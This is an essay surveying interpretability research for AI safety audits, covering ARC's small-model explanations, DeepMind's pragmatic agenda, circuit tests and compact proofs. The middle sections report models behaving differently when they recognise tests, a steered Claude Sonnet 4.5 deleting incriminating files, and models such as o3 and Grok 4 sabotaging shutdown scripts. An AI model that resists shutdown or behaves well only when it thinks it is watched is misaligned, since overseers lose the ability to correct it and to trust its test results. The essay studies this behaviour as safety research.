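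The smallest example in ARC's account has ten parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁. It does so according to the sign of

Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the possible inputs. In four regions, it is enough to know which of the two is larger. In the other two, they have to be almost equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. From this ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise, which is plausibly no more than training put in.

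The 432-parameter model finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, using 16 neurons. ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One, for example, tracks the largest number up to the step before last, and others track the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this idea to build a model by hand that is 99% accurate. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to those in the handmade one, so it still doesn't know how the trained model does the task.

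ARC's standard is far stricter than most safety questions require. For example, an auditor who only wanted to know whether the model keeps track of the largest number would already have an answer. But reading language models exhaustively requires methods that work on far larger networks, and ARC regards explaining these small ones as practically a prerequisite.

ARC wants to explain whole models partly to estimate the risk of very rare failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random testing could easily miss this, but an estimate based on the model's internals might not. ARC wants an algorithm to produce such estimates, so people might not have to read the explanation, and it says "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach. The work is at an early stage. In 2026 ARC launched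 a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to estimate the average activity of networks with random weights. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says doing the same for trained networks is "remarkably hard".

### Objections and replies

A model might be dangerous even if a complete list of its features contains only harmless ones. The AuditBench models that flatter Anthropic researchers need some way to represent the user's employer and some way to produce praise, which are both harmless, but the link between them is a problem. The 30 million features in Haiku's replacement model make about 450 trillion possible pairs, and a dangerous mechanism might involve many more than two features.

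Advocates can reply that they also want to explain the connections, and that sparse models have far fewer of them. This addresses the objection to a bare list of features, but researchers would still need to understand combinations. No single connection in the bracket circuit looks like a mistake. Gao and colleagues predicted the circuit's failures because they understood how the averaging and the threshold work together, and researchers would need that kind of understanding for every combination that might matter.

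Some researchers also worry that an explanation accounting for 99% of a model's performance could miss its most complex abilities, including the ones an auditor cares about most. Much of a language model's accuracy comes from simple regularities, such as which words tend to follow which. A sophisticated ability may affect only a few tokens in a long text, so it adds little to the average. ARC's ten-parameter model is a small example of how much of an explanation the final gain in accuracy can take up. About 22 of the 40 bits in its explanation are used to show that the coefficients are almost equal in two regions.

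An advocate could accept this and conclude that researchers should measure explanations on difficult tasks as well as on average. That would help with abilities they know to test for, but less with unknown ones, and finding those was one of the main reasons for reading the whole model.

Cost was already an objection to Filan's proposal. A commenter on his later essay pointed out that people's time made up more than 99% of the cost of an image classifier whose mechanisms people understood. The commenter guessed that even if the work grew only in proportion to the model's size, an understood system might cost 100 times as much as one nobody understood. Filan replied that nobody really knew how hard the problem was, because few people had tried. He also thought planning was more likely than image recognition to use crisp algorithms that people could write down.

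Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the aim altogether in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025). They argue that large networks are complex systems, so people can't expect to reduce their behaviour to mechanisms simple enough to grasp, and that years of work have yielded little of practical use. They would rather study a model's higher-level representations than explain it from its smallest parts up. Gao and colleagues accept that Hendrycks and Hiscott may be right about complexity, since capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

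The argument is strongest against the idea that one person could hold a full explanation in her head, but Filan asked for less than that. He thought the companies that make laptops collectively understand them well enough, even though no single engineer understands every part. The comparison makes neural networks seem easier to understand than they are, because engineers design laptops in parts that people can understand separately, and training doesn't require networks to have such parts.

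Nobody claims that a current method explains a frontier model. The essay argues that full understanding might be impossible but is worth a large bet because success would be so valuable. The hope is that small models will reveal patterns that recur in larger ones, and that each model researchers understand will make the next one easier. The commenter who raised the problem of incentives thinks a research programme is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That may justify the research, but a developer deciding whether to release a model this year can't wait for the results.

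## Why do others think targeted answers are enough?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to narrower safety problems.

### What the team argues

The team first argues that researchers have already made useful discoveries while understanding only a small part of a model. They found that models plan ahead, and they learned something about why real models deceive or resist shutdown.

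Complete reverse-engineering still looks far off. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away, and larger SAEs keep revealing concepts hidden in the errors of smaller ones. Self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Models built to be legible are too expensive to train at frontier scale. The behaviour that now worries people also tends to involve long written reasoning, random sampling and tool calls, which together require far more computation than a single next-word prediction.

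In a footnote, the team pictures a network as having some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It thinks past successes came from the legible part, and it is content to ignore or bound the tail. If this picture is right, an auditor can often learn why a model did something without reading most of the model. The picture is less helpful to an auditor who has to rule something out, because a hidden mechanism could be in the tail.

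The team describes reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. It does not call this ambitious work useless or ask anyone to stop it. Its advice is for the next person deciding what to work on, and it assumes that her priority is making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well and that she wants her work to help within about ten years. Someone who wants to understand networks for their own sake could accept most of the evidence and ignore the advice. The team admits that its more controversial demand is that ambitious work be judged, like everything else, by whether it helps with a task.

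### Tasks with checkable answers

The team insists on tasks because it has found that researchers easily fool themselves. It asks them to name a "North Star", a goal that would help with future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then choose a "proxy task", a problem on today's models whose answer they can check, such as suppressing that behaviour in one current model. A proxy task is good if success would make them more confident that they had moved towards the goal.

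Such a task can test understanding as well as control. For example, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and have other researchers look for it, or find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving. Any explanation that yields a falsifiable prediction supplies a proxy task. The team wants that prediction stated in terms that don't depend on interpretability. It regards "this feature represents test awareness and affects the output" as weak evidence, and prefers a result such as "steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail", which a person can check without trusting anyone's label for a feature.

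Researchers should also try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or adding a steering vector. They should build something more complicated only when these fail. Barez and colleagues note that prompting often controls behaviour better than methods that alter a model's internals. This advice goes further than question-driven reading, because the easiest way to answer a question may not involve reading the model's internals at all.

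However, success on a proxy task gives an auditor evidence about the method rather than the model she is auditing. If the method finds nothing in that model, she still has to know the method's detection rate to interpret the result.

### Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The team's main example is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The team says the tests had come to measure whether the model recognised a test rather than whether it was aligned. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%.

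Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* confirms these figures, but its findings are more mixed. The figures come from 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt an AI agent to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and misbehaved in none of the scenarios. The researchers wanted to know whether the model's awareness also affected its behaviour when it didn't mention a test.

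They chose 14 directions in the model's activity that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, for example

*v* = *a*("The following is a fictional scenario.") − *a*("The following is a real scenario.")

where *a* is the model's activity on the last token of the prompt. To push the model towards treating a scenario as real, they replaced its activity *x* with *x* − *cv* at every token, where *c* sets the strength.

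All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also produced misaligned actions, at a rate of 8–9% for the highest, but most produced them 1–5% of the time or not at all. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With one of the contrast vectors subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal.

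The researchers also steered with ten random SAE features and saw no misaligned actions, so not every strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. But they matched the random features in size to the other SAE features, while the contrast vectors varied in size. The control is therefore weaker evidence about the contrast vectors, one of which DeepMind's team singled out as the best method.

The effect also varied a great deal between sets of tests:

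| Set of tests | Unsteered model mentioned a test | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% figure is therefore the highest of 14 results on the most responsive set of tests. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength to make effects as visible as possible without garbling the output. This is a sensible way to look for a bad case, but it does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it thought a situation was real.

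An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios without steering. Anthropic concludes that test awareness explains only part of the newer model's improvement. The comparison may understate that improvement, since steering might have raised Sonnet 4's rates too. DeepMind's statement that the tests were measuring test awareness is too strong.

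It is also unclear why steering had this effect. A vector might mix test awareness with something about ethics, or steering might impair the model's reasoning. Anthropic thinks the first explanation is unlikely, partly because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, four of the SAE features predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance among responses that didn't mention a test, so they probably explain little of its natural variation.

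Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism, and that recognising a test might just remind the model of its principles. Developers still learned something important from the study about how far to trust a perfect score, without anyone having to trace a circuit. They would need to know much more to predict which real situations would bring out the misbehaviour.

### An answer that needed no circuit

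DeepMind's second example began with an apparent case of self-preservation. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, had built an environment in which a model solves mathematics problems at a computer terminal. The model learns that it will be shut down if it asks for the next problem. It can find and disable the shutdown script, and some models did this even when prompted to allow the shutdown.

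Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates why Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company's own model, resisted shutdown. Studying the internals of such a large model would have taken a lot of resources, so the researchers started with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Gemini appeared to treat finishing the problems it was given as its main goal. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation there.

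The change of prompt is stronger evidence here than the chain of thought. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but the researchers used it only to form a hypothesis, which they then tested. The result is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused the resistance in this environment. It doesn't rule out a general tendency to avoid shutdown that a clear order can override, because a model with that tendency would have passed the same test. One could also object that disabling a shutdown script to finish a task is worrying whatever the reason.

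The answer also doesn't carry over to every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, reports large differences between models and a strong dependence on wording. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. Palisade also tried telling models that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, this mostly reduced resistance, but OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged the shutdown, and the sabotage rate for xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade thought ambiguous instructions couldn't be the whole explanation.

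DeepMind's team acknowledges a similar exception among OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming. The team speculates that these models treat the script as another coding puzzle, but it can't check because outsiders have no access to their internals. The simplest method has failed or is incomplete for these models, and the team's own rule is that researchers should then try a harder one.

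### Why SAEs became a lower priority

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping they would give a readable version of any activity in a model and so make many other things easier. It judged progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed the model's activity for a given number of active features. Those scores improved, but nobody knew what they meant for safety. Perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody could say how much error an auditor could tolerate.

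The team learned more from a practical test. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activity. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. The SAE classifiers did worse than the linear probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team reduced its basic research on SAEs.

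Other researchers found much the same. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested SAE-based probes in conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce data, mislabelled examples and unfamiliar inputs, and found no advantage over good baselines. SAEs also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, until simpler methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early results repeatedly misled the researchers, and that the gains vanished once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline. DeepMind's team also reports poor results for SAEs on "unlearning" (removing knowledge from a model), but cites a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, although they did worse on the English-only data.

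SAEs did better when researchers didn't know what to look for. In one project that DeepMind's team supervised, researchers used SAEs to study why models make up facts. They came across features that seemed to respond to a person or thing according to whether the model had information about it. Steering with these features could make a model output a made-up answer instead of "I don't know", or output "I don't know" when it had the information. The researchers hadn't set out to find this signal, so they could not have trained a probe for it beforehand.

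The team concludes that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for usually does better by collecting examples of it and training a probe. This matters for question-driven reading, which needs someone to supply the questions. For example, a probe for test awareness is useful only to an auditor who already suspects that test awareness is a problem.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit used both kinds of tool. Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On the alignment tests, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had grown most. The model had also begun to remark on tests more often, so the researchers made test awareness their main question. A person still had to notice the clue, because the same lists included features for colons in data files and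 fragments of words. But each set of prompts had a list of only ten features, while the SAE's feature numbers run past one million.

### Investigations before release

Anthropic believed the Sonnet 4.5 study was the first pre-release audit of a frontier language model to examine the model's internals (a "white-box" audit), and it recommended making such audits standard. The company has continued the practice with at least one 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of part of that model's system card, lists white-box analyses alongside behavioural tests, including one that checked whether Claude models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it.

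Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) describes an alignment assessment that covers a very wide range of possible misbehaviour. This doesn't imply that the assessment also covers a wide range of the model's internals.

The Sonnet 4.5 card shows in detail which questions its auditors asked, which tools they used and what they left out. The researchers asked what had changed inside the model during the later stages of training, and whether its good behaviour depended on recognising tests. Besides the SAE and steering, they used a method that exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the method replaces the new model's score with

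new score + *α* × (new score − old score)

At *α* = 0 this is just the new model, and at *α* = 1 it doubles every change from the old one. Remarks about tests appeared more often and earlier in the exaggerated model's responses.

The audit's SAE covered only one layer, and the alignment assessment as a whole included no image inputs and no conversations in languages other than English. The researchers also reported finding no features for deception or secrecy when they compared the two versions, but warned that these experiments were "far from airtight". The comparison ranked features by how much they had changed, so a deception feature that was equally active in both versions would not have stood out.

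An investigation before release can also consist mostly of reading text. For Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind's team read transcripts from the model's training, looking for strange behaviour and signs of test awareness. They found both, including expressions of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". The search was broad, but it could find only problems that left a trace in what the model wrote.

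### What critics say

Some critics fear that the programme will reward whatever improves a score. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and a researcher who does it has to compete with methods that don't require that work. If she learns something real about the model but can't beat a simple baseline, she may have to drop the project. DeepMind's team accepts that a proxy task stops being a good guide once people optimise too hard for it. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically.

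The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the real goal. It also asks for strict comparison with baselines mainly when someone proposes a new method. A researcher who wants to explain something important needs a nontrivial prediction that comes true. This is a fair reply to the fear about baselines, but it still discourages work on ideas that nobody can yet turn into a prediction.

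A commenter on DeepMind's post had a different worry about proxies. Researchers can sometimes get a secret out of a model with a simple trick: they write the beginning of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let it continue. The commenter expects this to stop working once models are smart enough to notice it. Success on today's models could then be misleading, and researchers might learn more by training a model to know about the trick and testing the method on that model. A respondent welcomed artificial models built to test one specific thing, but doubted that exploring them more freely would reveal much about real ones.

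Targeted work may also miss problems that nobody has foreseen. The team recommends leaving room for exploration where surprises are likely, such as in training transcripts and real cases of bad behaviour. This should help with surprises that leave visible signs. Barez and colleagues recommend the ambitious approach for guaranteeing that harmful behaviour is absent. They rate it "high" for robustness to deception and the pragmatic approach "medium", but the "high" rating depends on someone producing a complete account.

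The most discussed objection is that the programme may crowd out basic science. One commenter argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will prove useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case with the history of the telescope. Around 1600, Venetian glassmakers produced spectacles, which were very useful, and the city's senators valued Galileo's telescope because it showed distant ships early. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and found moons orbiting Jupiter.

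A reader objected that Galileo had been struggling with major scientific questions for years and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The corrected story fits both sides fairly well, since Galileo had a question but could not have promised a result.

DeepMind's team replies that some of the field should do curiosity-driven work, though its members disagree about how much. The team thinks researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. It suggests that researchers explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task. If they don't find one, they could extend the period at most once.

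Some of the work DeepMind's team admires broke that rule. The team reports that Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet 4.5 steering study, uses objective tasks to check results at the end but doesn't find them useful for guiding the research. The steering study began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Another project Lindsey supervised spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent its usual persona. The researchers could then test whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to manipulate. DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser rules because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. That may be so, but a researcher can't easily know beforehand whether her own judgement is good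 enough to justify the same freedom.

The Newton commenter's deeper complaint was that engineering-style safety work relies on luck. He wanted methods that, if they worked, would let researchers know in advance that they had. A defender of the pragmatic approach replied that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps no one could know beforehand that the problem was solved. The two disagree about how much assurance safety work has to provide.

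## Can an answer about one mechanism be trusted when the rest is unread?

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asks what a person could do with "full understanding" of a model, and argues that every answer is either out of reach or not very ambitious.

Full understanding might mean being able to answer any question about a model without handing the question to another system. The commenter thinks this is impossible, because a model takes in more of the world's detail than a human mind can hold. A weaker standard is that a person can answer any one question, given plenty of time to read the relevant parts. But a perfect answer would still require showing that no structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which takes all the detail again. A still weaker standard accepts strong evidence instead of certainty. The commenter used to be more optimistic about meeting this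 standard, but now thinks self-repair and "negative heads" (attention heads that push against the right answer) make it hard in practice. The commenter also wonders why anyone would still call such a programme ambitious rather than pragmatic.

It is hard to dispute that nobody can hold a whole model in mind, but Filan, for one, never asked for that. It matters more to an auditor that hidden structure can undermine some answers about a mechanism but not others. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Haiku and it answered "Sacramento", the unread parts of the model were running too. Those parts may contain other routes to the answer, but they can't make it false that the Texas step influences it. They could overturn the claim that this step is the only route, or that Haiku will rely on it for the next prompt.

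When an answer about one mechanism depends on the rest of the model, something has to check the rest, but it need not be a human. Whether the answer can be trusted when no one has read the rest therefore depends partly on how good the available checks are.

### When removing a part changes nothing

A model may have two active components, A and B, that can each produce a refusal alone. If an auditor removes either one, the model still refuses, so testing them one at a time makes both seem irrelevant, even though the refusal depends entirely on the pair. She has to remove both at once to discover this.

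If a researcher doesn't know which components back each other up, the number of combinations to test grows quickly. A model with 100 components has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples, and about 10³⁰ sets of all sizes.

In this example B is active all along. A backup can also be idle until something else fails. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found such backups in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. The paper studied indirect object identification, the task of completing a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the paper's account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

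To check that they hadn't missed any copies, the researchers removed all three name movers at once. To their surprise, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. Of the eight heads with the most influence after the removal, four had closely resembled name movers beforehand, but one had seemed to copy the subject of the sentence, which here is the wrong name. Someone who had read that head in the intact model would probably not have guessed that it was a backup.

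The researchers discovered this without having to try all 487,344 possible triples of heads, because they already knew which heads did the same work and therefore which ones to remove together. Understanding one mechanism can therefore make its backups much easier to find, but it helps little with a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

Self-repair also occurs outside this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased to compensate. It warns against choosing components to study by how much their removal changes the output, since that measure doesn't fully reflect how the intact model works. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads and found self-repair across several model families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution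 instead of one narrow task. The repair was imperfect, which helps an auditor because removing a head will often leave some trace. However, the amount of repair varied a lot between prompts, and the model sometimes overcorrected.

Wang and colleagues also found two negative heads of the kind that worries the commenter. Interfering with them made GPT-2 favor the right name more strongly. If an auditor removes a group containing both helpful and negative heads, their effects could cancel, and she would again see little change.

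Measuring a head's direct effect can reduce these problems. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on another sentence, but only along the paths that reach the final answer without passing through other heads, so later heads could not compensate. They found the name movers this way, but they could find the backups only after removing the name movers, because an idle backup has almost no direct effect.

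### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues' full circuit has 26 heads. To test how well part of a model does the task, they defined *F*(*C*) as the average amount by which the score for the right name exceeds the score for the wrong one when only the circuit *C* is working. They switched off everything else by fixing it at its average output on similar sentences with three unrelated names. For the whole model *M*, *F*(*M*) is 3.56. They set three requirements, in which *C* ∖ *K* means the circuit without the components in *K*.

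- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. This guards against a circuit that can't do the task alone.
- Completeness: |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| should be small for every set *K* of components in the circuit. This guards against missing backups, because removing the same components should do the same damage to the circuit and the model.
- Minimality: for every component *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* of the others for which |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is large. This guards against padding. Without it, the best circuit would be the whole model.

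In the example with A and B, let *F* be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, since A alone is enough to cause refusal. But if the auditor removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 1, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit containing both A and B passes this test. To show that A belongs in that circuit, the auditor has to remove B first. Removing A then lowers the score from 1 to 0.

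The 26-head circuit scored 87% as well as the whole model, and every head in it changed the score by at least 1% of the original under some removal. It did worse on completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same components are removed from both. The researchers couldn't test every subset, so they tried removing random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps between circuit and model. They then searched for the set that would make the gap as large as possible, adding one component at a time, and found large failures that the earlier tests had missed, with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score.

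A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads was more faithful than the full one, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46, but even random removals showed that it was incomplete. An auditor who selected circuits for faithfulness alone would have chosen the simpler one.

These tests also cover only the attention heads, since Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running during them. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so even a perfect score on all three tests would have left an essential part of the computation unexplained.

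Although the circuit was incomplete, it helped the researchers predict when GPT-2 would make mistakes. The circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so they expected more errors if both names were repeated. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the model does with them.

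### Replacing activity with activity from other inputs

The results of all these tests depend on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined 12 neurons in a small language model that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The reduction also carried over to rephrased and new questions. But giving the neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions changed almost nothing, and their activity was nearly the same on every question. The tests therefore showed that the model needed the neurons' signal, but gave no evidence that the signal carried information about a particular capital.

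Causal scrubbing uses this kind of replacement to test an explanation of a circuit. Researchers first state exactly what each part of the circuit is supposed to depend on, then simultaneously make all the replacements that should be harmless if the explanation is right. If it is, the model should perform as well as before.

Wang and colleagues found that the heads steering GPT-2 away from the repeated name "John" and toward "Mary" carry information about both the position of the repeated name and, with a smaller effect, which name it is. Suppose a researcher had identified only the position signal. She could test her explanation by replacing the heads' output with their output on "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Bob handed a book to", where the repeated name is in the same position. If the heads carried only position, the model would still prefer "Mary" as strongly as before. The swap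 should instead weaken that preference, showing that her explanation is incomplete. A test that only checked whether the heads mattered would not reveal the missing signal.

Causal scrubbing has limits of its own. A vague explanation allows fewer swaps and so passes more easily. In the extreme case, an explanation in which every detail of the model matters allows no swaps and passes perfectly. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average score. The test also covers only the inputs the researchers sample, so it could easily miss a mechanism that responds to a rare trigger. And if an explanation passes, a different one might pass too.

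### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret the neurons in each sub-network as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

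This search required only faithfulness, so it would accept a sub-network that left out a backup. But the ambiguity also appeared when the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and used interventions to check whether the network's activity matched their steps. Both algorithms matched perfectly. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, so large models, which have a great deal to learn, might be less ambiguous.

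Language models provide similar evidence, though it is harder to interpret. Yavuz also studied two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is Simba and final answer is Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and set their activity to what it was when the model was asked only for the intermediate answer. In three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model favor the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

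One widely spread mechanism, rather than two separate ones, could explain this result. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so the answer changed once enough of them pushed the same way, and each half of the mechanism could supply enough push. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) makes this point mathematically. If contributions to the output approximately add, a large model has so many possible subsets of components that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same total. When the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, those subsets also give the same prediction.

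*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) supports the less worrying interpretation. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, across five models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same method can detect separate mechanisms, since it found a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two different rules. They conclude that the search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time.

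They also warn that a common way of testing circuits is too lenient because it keeps every outgoing connection from a component in the circuit, even those the search discarded. Keeping the discarded connections raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. He asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of how GPT-2 small completes the Mary and John sentences. Of the 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings he ran, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common account placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common in late layers. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still pointed to different layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. Unlike Makou and colleagues,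 Mahale found almost no agreement in how the circuits functioned.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Makou and colleagues used one search algorithm throughout, while Mahale combined many methods. About a third of his circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and two circuits that small could easily capture different fragments of one mechanism. But an auditor who has found a single circuit can't tell which study's findings apply to hers. Running the search again with a new random seed is a weak check. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports the same circuits across five seeds in a model with a billion parameters, but Mahale's seeds, which determined the sample of prompts, also made almost no difference, and his largest disagreements came from the choice of metric. She would learn more by changing the method and seeing which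 connections remain.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. If developers can reliably turn off a harmful behaviour using either of two circuits, it may not matter which is the "real" one. But if they remove one circuit and assume the behaviour has gone, the other may still produce it.

### Proving things about parts nobody understands

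Another approach is to bound how much the unread part could change the answer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers found that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to.

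The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy would be to run it on all 16.8 million possible sequences. This requires no understanding of how the model works, but it quickly becomes impossible as the inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues used the model's structure to shorten the proof. They showed that if the model is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences made from the same numbers, so a computer has far fewer cases to check. They shortened the proof further by using the whole explanation of the model, including the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number.

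| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the model's structure to check simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees get weaker because the explanation isn't exact. Wherever it leaves something out, the proof has to assume that the missing part does as much damage as possible, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". This responds directly to the commenter's dilemma, because the guarantee holds whatever the unexplained part contains, and nobody has to read it. Because of this worst-case assumption, they could prove only 70%, while the models achieved 99.9%. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models that fitted the explanation better. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore recommends compact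 proofs for grading explanations found by other methods.

Unexplained errors are a serious obstacle in larger models because they can compound. If an explanation is wrong by 0.1% of the signal at one layer, and each later layer could triple the error, then after ten more layers the error could be 59 times the size of the signal. In practice most errors probably don't grow like this, but a proof can't rely on that unless someone can show why. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their one-layer models. When they simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up, and suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

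A proof also needs a formal statement of what it proves. That statement is easy to write for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of deception that a computer could check against a model's weights. A guarantee about average accuracy can also allow rare failures, and an adversary needs to find only one. Accuracy of 99.92% allows mistakes on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million sequences.

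### Which answers survive

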